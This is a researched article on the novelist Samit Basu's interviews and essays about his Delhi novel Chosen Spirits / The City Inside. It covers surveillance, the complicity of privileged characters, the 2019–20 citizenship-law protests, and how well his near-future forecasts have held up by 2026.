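# Samit Basu's interviews on complicity, resistance and near-future technology in South Asia

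## Samit Basu, the Delhi novel and the interviews

Samit Basu (born in Kolkata in 1979) is an Indian novelist, screenwriter and comics writer, known mostly for science fiction and fantasy. His novel about Delhi at the end of the 2020s came out in India as *Chosen Spirits* in April 2020. A rewritten version, *The City Inside*, came out in North America in June 2022. Around both editions, Basu gave many interviews and wrote several essays on the questions behind the book: how comfortable people live alongside surveillance and political violence, what they can do about it, and how a novelist can write about a future so close that readers will soon be able to check it. He talks mainly about India, usually Delhi, but sometimes extends a point to "this part of the world".

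### Career and market

Basu began writing at 22. In *A Multimedia Artist in an Ever-changing World*, an interview in an academic journal, he told Marino (2023) that he had an idea for a novel one month into a course at the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad, dropped out and went home to write it. Penguin India published the novel, *The Simoqin Prophecies*, in 2003 and marketed it as the country's first science fiction and fantasy novel in English. Basu knew of no earlier one, but he assumes that plenty of older work would count, especially short fiction and fiction in India's other languages.

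*Simoqin* opened the Gameworld trilogy, a comic fantasy saga in which each region has its own mythology. Comics and children's books followed, and then two superhero novels, *Turbulence* (2012) and *Resistance* (2013), which SF Encyclopedia's *Basu, Samit* treats as his first books for a global audience. He also spent years writing screenplays that Indian studios thought too ambitious to make, so he eventually set one in a single flat. It became the Netflix film *House Arrest* (2019), which he co-directed. He drew on the film meetings and literary parties of those years for the Delhi novel, *Chosen Spirits*. In a 2022 interview, Den of Geek's *The City Inside*, he described watching fame change in India "with a mixture of fascination and horror". The novel was shortlisted for the JCB Prize, India's biggest literary award. *The Jinn-Bot of Shantiport*, a science fiction adventure set on another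 planet, came out in 2023.

In December 2020, The Week interviewed Basu about where such books fit in the Indian market, under the title *SFF in India still in early-growth stage* (SFF stands for science fiction and fantasy). Basu disagreed with the premise of the opening question, that Indian speculative fiction had moved on from retold myths to political, surreal and subversive work. He said there is still a large market for "muscular fantasy works that retell Hindu religious stories", especially nationalist ones. He attributed this to the rise of majoritarian nationalism in the wider culture, which has little to do with genre publishing. He regarded political and surreal fiction as a separate body of work that has never had access to a market of that size. General and literary imprints publish it, and critics and readers treat it as a kind of literary fiction. India has magazines, conventions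 and fan groups like those common in the West and East Asia, but all are at an early stage. He thought the field would become "mappable" once major publishers published about 20 such books a year.

Basu gave no sales figures, so this is a working writer's impression, though a consistent one. In an older conversation about *Turbulence*, Kindle Magazine's *Interview with Samit Basu*, he was already using the label "Hindu fiction" for fantasy that reinterprets the myths. He cannot mean all fantasy that draws on myth, since *Simoqin* is full of it. That book mixes several mythologies and makes fun of their assumptions, which is quite different from retelling one religion's stories to its own believers.

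### The Delhi of the novel

The main character is Bijoyini Roy, called Joey, who is 25 and upper-middle-class. She works as a Reality Controller, editing and managing the livestream of Indi, her ex-boyfriend from college. Indi is a "Flowstar", a celebrity on the Flow, the medium that has replaced today's social media. The streams are presented as Indi's real life, but a team scripts them to suit the policies of its corporate bosses. In *Dystopia is here*, an interview for the news site Firstpost, Jha (2020) suggested that Joey has "totalitarian control" over the stream. Basu disagreed and compared her to a good magazine editor, or to a television showrunner who neither owns the show nor stars in it but is still responsible for its quality and for everyone working on it.

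Rudra, the other main character, is the younger son of a rich and shady family and has been hiding from them in a poor immigrant neighbourhood. His father's death brings him back, and Joey impulsively offers him a job that gives him a way out. Mandal's *Review of Chosen Spirits/The City Inside*, in the journal of the Science Fiction Research Association, gives the fullest account of the plot around the two of them. At the funeral, Rudra learns of a plan to rank every citizen by purchases, movements, words and displays of emotion. Only a small elite will see the scores, and the people ranked will never know. An investor named Nikhil offers to buy Indi's digital identity permanently, so that his face and voice could keep performing without him. Joey and Indi refuse. Then a clip of Indi sexually assaulting a make-up artist appears on a rival's stream, and Indi signs the deal to save his career.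 Nobody does anything for the victim while they rush to limit the damage.

The open resistance comes from minor characters: a porn performer called DesiBryde who wears the masks of religious leaders, a graffiti artist from the Dalit castes (those at the bottom of the caste order), and a journalist whose videos vanish from the Indian internet within seconds. Joey and DesiBryde start to talk about working together, but there is no revolution at the end.

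Many different groups watch people in this city. The privileged wear a smartatt, a smart tattoo on the wrist that reads hormones and stress levels and passes them to an AI assistant, which can then order coffee or book a therapy session. Basu told Jha that the poor get cruder trackers embedded in their bodies. In the novel, farmers who march in protest must walk in single file and submit to face scans. Cleaners and pest-control crews may leave cameras in the kitchen. The residents' association of Joey's gated community keeps ledgers, and it would record her concern in them if she asked aloud what the militia was doing with the people in rags outside. Joey lists companies, foreign governments, religious bodies, gangs, hackers and "sometimes other algorithms" among the watchers. Early in the book, she and her brother break up a political quarrel between their parents and put on a puppy-adoption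 show, because such talk could bring a van of murderers to the door if anyone overheard it.

Basu's sympathies in that scene lie mostly with the heroine's parents, which might surprise a reader. He said on a podcast made by Literary Hub and Tor Books, a sister imprint of the novel's American publisher, that this was the first novel he had written in which he identified most with the parents. They are his own generation, grown older. In the exchange, printed in Literary Hub's *Is Technology… Bad?*, he describes them as people who "were promised one country" and got another.

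The Indian title refers to the people who do well in such a city. It comes from a poem about Delhi by the Urdu poet Mir Taqi Mir, and Basu told Mandal that the poem suited both the city of the powerful and the characters' conformist workplace. In Writer Interviews' *Samit Basu* (2022), he explained that his agent proposed the American title because the Indian one sounded too spiritual for a book that people would read as dystopian or cyberpunk.

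### Surveillance capitalism

Reviewers and scholars often explain the novel through "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's name for a kind of business she described in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). A company offers a device or a service and records what people do with it. It uses some of this data to improve the service. It uses the rest, which Zuboff calls behavioural surplus, to forecast what those people will do next, and sells the forecasts to other businesses. Those businesses are the customers, and the users are the raw material. Companies can make their forecasts more reliable by helping them come true, so they have a reason to nudge people towards the behaviour they have predicted.

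Mandal follows Zuboff in using the house as an example. Around 2000, researchers at Georgia Tech designed an "Aware Home" full of sensors and assumed that the data would belong to its residents. Today, a smart thermostat sends its data to the maker's servers, and from there to third parties. Joey's parents live with an advanced stage of this development, and she has to explain to them that it is "your own house spying on you now".

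The concept fits the Flow and the smartatts well. Springer Nature Communities' *Localising surveillance capitalism*, researchers' summary of their own paper on the novel, goes further and finds in the book what Zuboff calls instrumentarian power, which controls people by steering their behaviour through networked devices, without needing force. That seems only half right, because the state in Basu's Delhi can use force and so does not depend on steering behaviour. Militias clear slums, girls disappear after going to a protest, and Joey's parents keep quiet because they are afraid of being killed.

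Basu's account is also broader than Zuboff's. He told Jha that authoritarian states grab people's data, while neoliberal ones trick people into handing it over. Both happen in India, where families and local authorities have also watched people for centuries and now have new tools for it. Surveillance capitalism describes only part of this, since a family that checks a suitor's caste and sexual history isn't selling predictions to anyone.

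### The citizenship-law protests

The politics of the novel come from a particular winter. In December 2019 India's parliament amended the citizenship law to give migrants from Pakistan, Bangladesh and Afghanistan a quicker route to citizenship if they belonged to one of six religions. Islam was not among the six. Opponents feared that the law, together with a planned national register, would leave Muslims in particular having to prove that they were citizens at all, and protests spread across the country. The best known was a sit-in led by Muslim women at Shaheen Bagh, a neighbourhood in south-east Delhi, which lasted until police cleared it in March 2020 as the pandemic lockdown began. (Den of Geek describes the protests as being against changes to the constitution. The law was an ordinary statute.)

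In the novel, Shaheen Bagh "exists only in memory", and Joey refuses to learn the place's new name. As a girl she went to demonstrations with her parents and looked up to the student leaders. In *Ian Mond Reviews Chosen Spirits by Samit Basu*, Mond (2020) quotes her calling them "the children of blood and fire". She remembers how glad people were to discover they were not alone. The movement lost, and blasphemy laws, mass removals of citizenship and re-education camps followed. People now call the whole period "the Years Not To Be Discussed". A shopping mall stands on the ruins of Delhi's most prestigious postgraduate university. Mandal connects the university with Jawaharlal Nehru University, where a mob attacked students in January 2020.

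It is hard to say how much the protests shaped the book. Basu told Den of Geek that the novel came from his private anxieties and from watching teenagers, supposedly narcissistic and always online, take risks in the street for causes that hardly touched their own lives. But in May 2020 he told Jha that he had started writing four years earlier. The protests may have changed the late drafts and given the young characters their past, but he began the book before them. Mandal also lists the protests against India's farm laws as part of the context in which Basu wrote. Parliament passed those laws in September 2020, five months after *Chosen Spirits* appeared, so the marching farmers in the 2020 text must have some other source.

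### The record of what Basu said

Most of the interviews from 2020 are Indian journalism. The *Chosen Spirits* page on Basu's website lists interviews with Firstpost, Mint, the Khaleej Times, two supplements of The Hindu, the newsletter Dear Reader and the book programme Books on Toast. After the JCB shortlisting, the arts magazine Platform published another, *Samit Basu*, in which he talks about people like himself who can stay safe if they stay silent. The Firstpost, Platform and The Week interviews are all printed as questions and answers. Firstpost and The Week both label theirs as excerpts, so an editor decided what to include.

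Several other conversations survive as recordings with a few lines of description, including a talk with the journalist Deepanjana Pal for the Jaipur Literature Festival, a September 2020 comedy podcast (IVM Podcasts' *Ep. 563*), and a June 2022 episode introduced in Gibson's *Author Chat* (2022). The descriptions are weak evidence for Basu's opinions, because hosts and publicists wrote them. The phrase "catastrophic impact of technology" in *Deepanjana Pal*, for example, is the Jaipur Literature Festival's. The notes to another podcast, Belongg's *Creating Diverse Worlds*, refer to Basu's "dystopian view" of Delhi but later call the same novel "anti-dystopian", which is Basu's own word for it. The headline of Literary Hub's *Why India, and Not China or the US, Represents the Most Chilling*, for an episode of the podcast Keen On, ranks India as the most chilling vision of the high-tech future,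 but that ranking is the headline writer's. Ahmedabad University's *Global AI Narratives India* (2021) gives the programme for a March 2021 workshop on stories about AI and lists Basu on the science fiction panel, but does not record his remarks.

Basu wrote essays for the American release, and these are the best evidence because he wrote them himself. The most useful is *When Is A Dystopia Just The Real World?*, a guest piece for the writer Sarah Gailey's newsletter. *An Immigration Advisory for Fictional Dystopias* is satire written as an official notice and needs to be read as such. Two print interviews, one by Marino and one in Clarion West's *Q&A* for a writing workshop where Basu taught in 2023, date from after the publicity season.

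Much of the 2022 material is publicity. A line at the top of the Den of Geek interview states that Tordotcom, the novel's American publisher, sponsored it, so the article's praise for the book counts for little. Basu's quoted answers are more reliable because they agree on the main points with what he wrote under his own name, including that telling the story through Delhi's poorest people would have felt exploitative.

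Reviews in Locus and on Tor.com are easy to mistake for interviews with Basu. Mond reviewed the first edition for Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, and Wolfe (2022) reviewed the second in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews The City Inside by Samit Basu*. Basu's own list, *Interviews/Profiles/Features/Events*, includes no Locus interview, but the list is incomplete and omits even the Firstpost interview of 2020. Tor.com, the magazine site linked to the publisher, ran an essay by Basu (2022), *How to be a protagonist when you're not the Chosen One*, on the day of release, 7 June 2022. Its other piece from that month, *A Needed Twist on Cyberpunk* (2022), is a review by the critic Alexis Ong. *The City Inside*, a page on Basu's website, links to two extracts, one following Joey and one following Rudra, and both are fiction.

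Lines from the novel need the same care. One character says that the state funds and controls the resistance, and Jha asked Basu whether government and opposition in India had really become that hard to tell apart. "I don't know," Basu answered. He said he had no inside information but could offer a theory about the novel's India, ten years in the future, where nobody can tell who runs the country.

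## Complicity and resistance among the privileged

When Jha interviewed Basu in May 2020, many Indians were worried about how Aarogya Setu, the government's contact-tracing app, might use their data. Jha asked about the smartatt, which passes for a wellness product but can also screen potential partners by sexual history, class and caste. Basu mentioned data grabs, trickery and older surveillance by families and local authorities, but added that none of this affects everyone equally.

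Basu told Marino that people in different layers of society differ in how much choice they have about using the same technology, what others force on them, and what they gain and lose from it. In the novel, for example, the privileged have smartatts while the poor have crude implants.

From this inequality Basu gets to an argument about people like himself. He never set it out in one place, but it can be put together from three interviews:

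1. The more access people have to whoever runs the surveillance, the less the rules bind them. "Above a level of privilege, the rules don't apply," he told Jha.
2. People like Joey and Rudra are below that level, but they can live safely and do very well if they conform to rules that keep changing.
3. They pay for this. In Platform, Basu said he wanted to write about people who can stay safe while the country collapses, "in exchange for silence, collaboration and apathy".
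4. What they have to decide, then, is a matter of degree. Basu told Den of Geek that his own struggle is over "how much to look away and how much to engage".

The second step holds only for people in the middle. Chopra, the powerful man Rudra follows around at the funeral, has no need to conform. People at the bottom gain very little by conforming. The protesting farmers in Mandal's account submit to searches through implants in their necks, and the militia still herds away people in rags whom the neighbours would call terrorists or spies. Because the rules keep changing, the risks can also grow. Joey's parents could once argue about politics at home safely, but now it might get them killed.

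### Complicity, coercion, ignorance and apathy

Basu's closest term for this is "collaboration", which is if anything harsher than "complicity". He does not use "complicity" in his printed answers to Jha, Platform, Den of Geek and Marino, or in the two main essays he wrote for the American release. Critics do use the word. In a review for Strange Horizons, an online magazine of speculative fiction, Ishita Singh writes that Joey has to confront "her complicity in maintaining and protecting unequal and oppressive structures". Ong, in *A Needed Twist on Cyberpunk*, admires how well Basu captures the half-truths people tell themselves to feel better about their complicity. Her example is Tara, an aspiring Flowstar who talks a good deal about feminism but changes nothing. In one scene, Tara reminisces about student protests while promoting a supermarket on the site of the demolished university.

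"Complicity", the critics' word, suits Basu's argument if it means helping to keep a harmful system going, by work, conformity or silence, when one could do otherwise. That last condition matters a great deal in this city, where Mond notes that people who speak out tend to disappear. Nobody could blame Joey for drowning out her parents' quarrel with a puppy show if the alternative was a van of murderers, because she would be acting under coercion. Her silence about the people in rags outside her gate is harder to judge. She fears being marked as a potential troublemaker in the residents' association's ledger. She has also seen Flowstars and Reality Controllers fade out of the industry after someone spotted them at a protest. A mark in a ledger could lead to worse, and losing a career is serious, but the smaller the threat, the more her silence is her own choice.

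The citizens in the secret ranking can't object to scores they have never heard of, but Joey can't plead ignorance, because she knows how things work behind the scenes. Basu told Jha that this disillusioned Joey long ago. Mandal describes her as tormented by "Real Thoughts", which she gets rid of by working on her clients' stories.

Rudra's ignorance is more comfortable. He says he doesn't know what his caste is, though he could have found out whenever he liked. His brother Rohit, who is awful but more realistic about power, replies that only privilege lets him say so, and that all of Rudra's liberal friends have jobs that match their caste. Subramanian and Bhatia (2020), two editors at Strange Horizons, discussed the scene in a conversation about fiction set in Delhi, and Subramanian called the denial typical of the upper castes.

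Apathy, the last item on Basu's list, doesn't fit Joey, who begins the book feeling guilty about missing a protest. Complicity doesn't require apathy, because a person who feels guilty and goes to work anyway is as useful to the system as one who feels nothing. Basu may still be right to include it, if people who look away for long enough stop caring.

Basu is not sure that looking away is always wrong. In the newsletter essay, he calls the ability to do it "impeccable, wholly justifiable, often necessary". This is partly sarcastic, but he seems to half mean it, because he also admits that he finds the conditions of Delhi's poorest people "impossible to process". Nobody could take in all the suffering within half an hour's drive. If so, the fault must lie mostly in what people keep doing while they look away, which in Joey's case is her job.

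### Joey's job

Basu rejected Jha's suggestion that Joey has totalitarian control over Indi's stream, and compared Joey to a good editor or a showrunner. He is surely right about control, since Joey doesn't own the stream, her bosses set its policies, and she is under surveillance herself. Mandal finds Joey's job title ironic for much the same reasons. Joey does have influence, though. Ong points out in *A Needed Twist on Cyberpunk* that Joey works by watching people directly, while rival producers rely on algorithms and remote controls, and that this is why Indi is so watchable. According to the publisher's blurb, she has "considerable culture power" but is too busy with daily crises to notice.

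Basu's reply addresses only domination, but the more serious charge against Joey is that she contributes. Editors who don't own the magazine still choose what goes into it. While Joey picks the stories most likely to keep Indi's followers, police and a builders' militia are emptying a slum near her home.

In Mandal's summary, after Indi assaults a make-up artist and the clip leaks, damage control buries the question of justice for the victim. Mandal doesn't say who did what, but looking after Indi's image is Joey's job. The comparison with a showrunner makes this look worse, because Basu told Jha that a showrunner is responsible for the "overall welfare of the people working in it", which would include make-up artists. The leak also put the team under pressure by pushing Indi into signing away his digital identity, but that doesn't explain why nobody helped the woman.

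Basu wrote this plot, so he can hardly have meant that Joey is innocent. He was more likely objecting to the word "totalitarian", which implies that an overworked 25-year-old is a dictator. Singh reads the later part of the novel as Joey's reckoning with the "monster" she has become, which starts when someone throws a bucket of pink paint at her.

### Acting late, and on a small scale

Most adventure stories have what screenwriters call an inciting incident, an early event that pushes a reluctant hero into action. Basu told Den of Geek that he came to see this as the point where his novel should end. Joey and Rudra spend nearly the whole book struggling with their reluctance, and he hadn't expected that struggle to be enough for a novel. This structure fits his argument, because deciding to act is the hard part for people whom the system treats well, and a story that resolved it in thirty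 pages would suggest otherwise.

Their actions afterwards are modest. Joey talks to DesiBryde about working together, and in Singh's account she ends up managing a new set of Flowstars and trying to improve the world one stream at a time. Rudra and the journalist Zaria Salam go to Cyber Bazaar, a market for pirate technology, get rid of their smartatts and drop off the grid, but the novel doesn't show their fight with the powerful.

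In *How to be a protagonist when you're not the Chosen One*, Basu explains that he stopped asking how Joey and Rudra could save the world and started asking what world they *could* save, which turned out to be slivers of it. They do what they can, "each according to their privileges", and help "movements they were strangers to". The first phrase adapts the socialist slogan about abilities and needs, and treats privilege as a source of obligation. Joey and Rudra are latecomers to a resistance that other people started. Basu thinks real change would take whole communities several generations.

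One worry is that the regime can tolerate resistance on this scale. Nikhil, the investor, wants a digital Indi who could become a film star, a spiritual healer or a social justice activist, depending on what the public wanted that year. A stream with better politics might be one more product of this kind, and Joey is still doing the same job. Basu has no real test for telling resistance from such a product. The closest he comes is a list of questions in the same essay, including "Whose interests are you really acting in?" and what the reader is willing to sacrifice. Rudra does better than Joey on the question of sacrifice. Basu also told Marino that politics, not art, will win the key victories against inequality and post-truth, so he can't expect too much of Joey's streams or his own novels.

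One of Basu's remarks to Jha seems to undercut all this. After saying that nobody in the novel's India can tell who runs the country, he said that he could not guess how much of this was already true and did not want to know. He added that all he wanted was a "normal, peaceful" life, much as his two main characters do, and that he had no desire to save a world whose workings he knew nothing about.

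This is a weak defence of doing nothing, because people who would rather not know can't use their ignorance as an excuse. But it illustrates his argument very well, since Basu is doing in an interview what his characters do in the book. The wish behind it is decent. In the newsletter Dear Reader, which Mandal quotes, he had said that his characters want the same thing, "the ability to cope with a regular day".

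By 2022 Basu was less relaxed about it. In *How to be a protagonist when you're not the Chosen One*, he writes that people who say the world can't be saved are probably "essentially okay with things staying as they are". He is just as critical of self-appointed saviours, who he says should check whether anyone asked for their help. His 2020 and 2022 statements are compatible if in 2020 he was refusing only to be a saviour, not to help. But he may have changed his mind, or answered a serious question lightly in 2020.

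### Privileged narrators

Basu gives a moral reason and a practical one for telling the story through well-off people. In the newsletter essay, he wrote that trying to inhabit the trauma of Delhi's marginalised people "seemed exploitative", and he kept his viewpoint characters at levels of privilege above his own. (In Platform he had called them people like himself, so the gap can't be very wide.) He also told Den of Geek that as soon as he went even a little further down the social scale, the story became one of physical survival. The practical reason is the better one for this book, because a novel about whether to look away needs characters who are able to do so.

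But it depends on a doubtful picture of everybody else. Singh lists the people who lead the resistance in the novel: Raja of Cyber Bazaar, his girlfriend Laxmi, who is a domestic worker, the Dalit graffiti artist E-Klav, a Dr Magan from Berbera, and Zaria Salam, who is Muslim. All of them are outside the privileged circles of caste, class and religion, and they have already made the decision that takes Joey the whole book. So survival is not the only story to tell about people below Joey's level. Basu must have known this, since he invented them, and he still left them at the edge. Singh recommends the novel highly but finds it frustrating to see so many strands left unexplored because readers are stuck with Joey's view. (Rudra gives them a second view, though hardly a poorer one.)

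Subramanian and Bhatia make the best case for keeping the resisters at a distance from Joey. Late in the book, she takes the metro to Cyber Bazaar, which used to be the electronics market at Nehru Place, and comes across resistance work by people she would never normally meet. Subramanian says that in a different sort of book this would happen near the beginning, and they would invite her in. Subramanian liked that she and their world remain alien to each other here. Bhatia thought the portrayal was sympathetic without claiming a familiarity that the class divide makes impossible, and was glad that Basu hadn't romanticised the resisters.

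E-Klav's behaviour supports the editors' view. According to Singh, the artist refuses to work with upper-caste liberals like Joey, and a chapter from E-Klav's point of view would have given readers like Joey the access that E-Klav denies her. But Bhatia says that neither the two editors nor Basu belong to the world of the resisters, so the editors who approve of leaving out such a chapter are in much the same position as Joey.

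In *Exploring Dalit-Futurism in Caste-Flavored Techno-Scientific Worlds*, Naik (2023) gives the resisters a much bigger part. Naik uses "Dalit futurism" to mean a way of reading Indian science fiction that focuses on what happens to caste when technology changes. It draws on B. R. Ambedkar, a leading critic of the caste system. Naik finds that caste adapts very well in the novel. Chopra, an "access-caste Brahmin" who has turned inherited connections into direct links to power, invests in an app for selling lower-caste people, immigrants and climate refugees. Marginalised people used the Flow early on to make themselves heard, until upper-caste businesses took it over.

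Naik argues that E-Klav and DesiBryde are together building a counter-culture based on Ambedkar's slogan, "Educate. Agitate. Organize", and compares them to real Dalit activists who work in many media because the mainstream press ignores them. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the resisters are only decoration, but it answers Singh's complaint less well, because a reader can understand E-Klav's politics and still not know what E-Klav fears.

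In *When Fiction Knows Us Better Than Technology* (2026), a Springer Nature Communities summary of a study of caste and data for general readers, the researcher takes a similar view of technology, arguing that digital inequalities often reinforce older hierarchies instead of replacing them. Access to information itself becomes a privilege, and the people who control data can decide what opportunities others get. Basu similarly told Jha that privilege determines who gets any sort of truth in the novel's India. The paper's title mentions caste, but the summary discusses only social hierarchies in general, so Naik is the better guide to how caste survives.

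The same account also shows how the choice of narrator can mislead even a careful reader. The researcher values fiction for letting us feel what these systems are like for "ordinary people", but the example is Joey, who has an AI assistant and lives in a gated neighbourhood with clean air and water. One of the farmers with neck implants would be a better example, but none of them narrates. Basu relies on readers to account for the narrator's privilege themselves. He reminded Marino that the protagonists are all privileged, "so if that seems dystopian …", and didn't finish the sentence.

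## Writing a near future that events overtake

Basu told Den of Geek that he first planned a book in several parts, with ten-year jumps between them and enough invented technology to take South Asia to the middle of the century. He gave it up because it "was all pretty depressing" and because the plots felt artificial. Their heroes would hack the evil corporation and save the day, but he didn't believe that gadgets, or even revolutions, would fix problems that have existed in the region for millennia.

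Basu thinks social change takes generations, and the ten-year jumps he dropped could have shown a generation's work succeeding or failing. *Chosen Spirits* has to stop while Joey and DesiBryde are still talking. But he wanted the book to be "as real as possible", and he would have had very little reality to draw on for a scene set in 2050.

Basu arrived at his new date by limiting himself to people, places and technology he could observe. He found that he had "landed just 10 years in the future". The ten years are approximate. Mandal sets the novel in the late 2020s, and Singh, in Strange Horizons, sets it at the turn of the 2030s.

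### Building from what already existed

In the newsletter essay, Basu wrote that he "built the world off the news and non-fiction". One example is Jawaharlal Nehru University, which is already gone in the novel. Mandal notes that in November 2019 a member of parliament from the ruling party proposed closing it for two years. In another scene, young fascists invoke Netaji (the independence leader Subhas Chandra Bose) as they march with advertisements for vegetarian restaurants on their backs. When Jha asked about this scene, Basu said that vegetarian Bengali authoritarians who claim Bose for values he opposed "already exist", and that there would be more of them in a decade.

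Singh points out that Basu describes only the present and lets the future unfold from it, because readers who know the protests and the residents' associations can work out the rest. Readers elsewhere don't know them. Basu accepted this, and told Den of Geek that he expected the book to be less relatable the further from Delhi it was read. The opening gave him trouble even though the material was familiar. In a June 2022 Q&A with Marshal Zeringue for Writer Interviews, he said he had thrown away the first 7,000 words and started again, because he had to set up a world and a mood without much plot to help him.

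His rule for technology was stricter. He used only projections of things that someone had already invented, "at least in prototype", and concentrated on what people in Delhi would do with them. So the novel has a market for pirate technology, which one critic cited by Mandal calls "jugaadpunk", after the Hindi word for an improvised fix. The rule excludes magic gadgets, but also anything that no laboratory had built when he was writing. A prototype proves only that a device can work, not that people will put up with it. Joey's smartatt itches constantly, which might have made it fail in a real market.

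Basu's last limit was to use locations, homes and professions he knew well, and characters who were "mashups" of people he knew. He told Platform that he wanted familiar spaces but "above all" familiar people. This helps most in the scenes of Joey at work, because Basu had sat through years of film meetings. It also keeps the book close to his own circle, so it describes the future of Delhi's media business in far more detail than the future of its farms.

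### The pandemic and the second edition

Basu wrote on his website that he was "rewriting frantically" for the four years before *Chosen Spirits* came out. When the book was published, India was a few weeks into its first lockdown, and the government had just released its contact-tracing app, Aarogya Setu, which used a phone's Bluetooth and location data.

Jha compared the app to the novel's smartatts, since both involve surveillance that people accept because it is presented in the language of health. Basu took no credit for the likeness. He said he had started the book too early for it to be about "the latest version of this surveillance escalation", and that there would be many more. The comparison works better for the language than for the devices, because the smartatt is a privileged person's accessory and Aarogya Setu was a government app for anyone with a smartphone. In the same answer,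 Basu listed pandemics among the disasters that would distract people from how bad they felt about surveillance. In the spring of 2020, the pandemic had also given the government a reason to increase surveillance.

The first edition does mention disease, when Nikhil, the investor, boasts that the public "wouldn't know if there was another epidemic happening right now". But a book that went on sale in April 2020 could hardly describe the following year. This is a problem for a novel set ten years ahead, though not for one set in 2150. Joey is 25, so her memories of growing up cover years that Basu's first readers had yet to live through. He had to invent those years, and the real ones turned out differently.

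For the American edition, Basu made what he called a "large rewrite" to work the events of 2020 and 2021 into the characters' past. Wolfe quotes Joey's list of what her parents refuse to face, which now includes "the repeated pandemic-wave collapses". The Years Not To Be Discussed now feature oxygen blockades and rivers full of corpses, which recall the spring of 2021, when Indian hospitals ran short of oxygen and bodies floated down the Ganges. Basu also added a final chapter called "Deleted Scenes". The plot Wolfe describes is otherwise much the same as the one in reviews of the first edition, so the biggest changes were probably to the backstory.

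Wolfe concludes that *The City Inside* is "hardly the future at all", and Basu came close to agreeing. He told Zeringue that the novel "aims to be a very small exaggeration of present-day India", and that the real world of 2022 would have surprised his teenage self more than the imaginary one.

"Very small" is hard to accept as a description of every exaggeration in the book. In the 2020 text, a Singapore property tycoon advertises for partners in an organ-farm business, and the television debate is about how much of such a farm foreigners should be allowed to own. The debate slightly exaggerates how business news treats a scandal, but the farm itself is a large exaggeration. Basu's phrase describes his characters' behaviour much better than what happens to the people outside their gates.

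### Checking the forecasts in 2026

In reviews that Basu collected on his website, The Hindu Weekend calls the novel "uncannily prophetic", while Mint finds it "less speculative fiction and more caustic investigation of the times we live in". Mint's description is probably more accurate. A writer who extends a trend from this year's newspapers will look like a prophet if the trend continues, and over a few years many trends do. *When Fiction Knows Us Better Than Technology* similarly praises the book's "near-now" setting for extending technologies that many people already use. A remark from 2020 counts as foresight only if it matches something that changed between 2020 and 2026.

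Basu made several forecasts to Jha about the real India, but some, such as that surveillance would escalate many more times, are too general to test. The most specific is that "we are on a very clear journey towards extreme privacy loss, data-tracker bands", with on-body tracking to follow. His remarks on AI assistants, propaganda and access to truth are not forecasts, because they describe the novel's India, which he called far more optimistic than anything people would actually face. He gave no date for the bands, and the novel's world was a decade away, so late 2026 is early to check.

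**Tracker bands** have partly come true. Wearable trackers are common in India, and a 2026 Hindustan Times shopping guide to health-tracking watches is titled *India has no shortage of smartwatches, but these stand out*. But fitness bands were on sale there well before 2020, so Basu was describing something that already existed. If Basu meant bands that people can't refuse, the nearest case is the tracking of people on bail. JP (2026) argues in *Digital Coercion* that automated surveillance as a bail condition violates Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. This tracking is compulsory, but JP discusses biometric checks, digital tracking and Google Maps, which suggests phones more than bands.

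Basu's guess about on-body tracking hasn't come true, or hasn't yet. A smartwatch sits on the body, but its owner can take it off. Smart tattoos haven't replaced it, and neck implants for the poor are still fiction. One likely reason is that phones made them unnecessary, since most people carry one all day and pay for it themselves. Cameras can track people without any device on the body. In *We Need To Remove The Halo Around AI* (February 2026), Kalia asked two Indian researchers about AI as a weapon and said that attention so far had gone to facial recognition and to DigiYatra, which lets air passengers use their faces as boarding passes. Basu's farmers have implants and also submit to face scans, and the scans were the better guess.

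Basu's picture of AI assistants for the better-off has partly come true. Assistants have arrived, but it is much less clear that they belong to the privileged. In February 2026 Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, an international meeting that drew around 250,000 people by some reports. According to Ganesh (2026), in *Dreams and Realities in Modi's AI Impact Summit*, billboards of the prime minister around the city carried promises that included "democratising access to AI". Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian technology company, brought 1,553 rural women to an "immersion program" on using AI in their work. The slogan and the training scheme suggest that companies and the government want poor people as users, which Basu's picture of a luxury on the wrist leaves out. They don't show how many poor Indians use an assistant, or whether it is as good as a rich person's. Ganesh sees a different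 inequality, in which data labellers, artisans and delivery riders keep using AI and working for its makers until it produces some real value.

**Basu's prediction of more sophisticated propaganda and distraction has probably come true.** Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, the researchers Kalia interviewed, work at IT for Change, a non-profit that studies technology and society. They said that Indians are "mute spectators to bots and troll armies running amok", and that synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video made by AI, had given this "new dimensions". This is expert opinion, and the interview includes no measurements. Only the synthetic media are new, since bots and troll armies were already familiar by 2020, when Singh's review of the first edition complained of fake news on WhatsApp and fear-mongering television anchors. Basu's prediction was also broad, because he said only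 that the means would be "more sophisticated", which would probably have been true in any decade.

Basu predicted that access to any sort of truth would depend on privilege "in a far more organised way than it is today", but this has not been shown to have happened. Paywalls restrict some news to readers who can afford it, but they did so in 2020 too. Confirming the forecast would require evidence that well-connected Indians now get reliable information through channels closed to everyone else, and that this has become more systematic. Gurumurthy and Chami call for "epistemic rights", meaning protection for a society's shared knowledge and its ability to make sense of things, but they are worried about AI's effect on everyone's knowledge rather than about privileged access. The novel's secret gatherings, where powerful people hear the real news, are fictional and so can't confirm the forecast.

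### The company that owns a face

In the novel, Nikhil buys Indi's digital identity and expects companies to create celebrities soon without signing a real person. This is the book's boldest guess, though Basu never offered it to Jha as a forecast. Basu was doing more than extending a headline here, although by his own rule some prototype must have existed.

Copying people's faces with AI has since become easy. Gurumurthy and Chami mention the non-consensual intimate images that people generated with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. But the people who made those images didn't buy the likenesses, and they needed neither a contract nor a blackmail clip. Neither Kalia's interview nor Ganesh's report describes an Indian performer who sold an identity outright, so that part of the plot remains unconfirmed.

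Basu returned to the idea in *What Would Akanda Do?*, a short story that the magazine Issues in Science and Technology published on 27 February 2026. It shows how he treated the subject once the tools were real. The story is set in a Mumbai where the rich still have smartatts, the poor still have neck implants, and a powerful man called Chopra still gives orders. Avi Desai, an ageing film star, has sold his image rights. AI versions of him now play heroes such as Akanda, Defender of Greater Indian Values, and Avi learns about most of his hits from two poor children, Bharat and Kuhu, who worship him.

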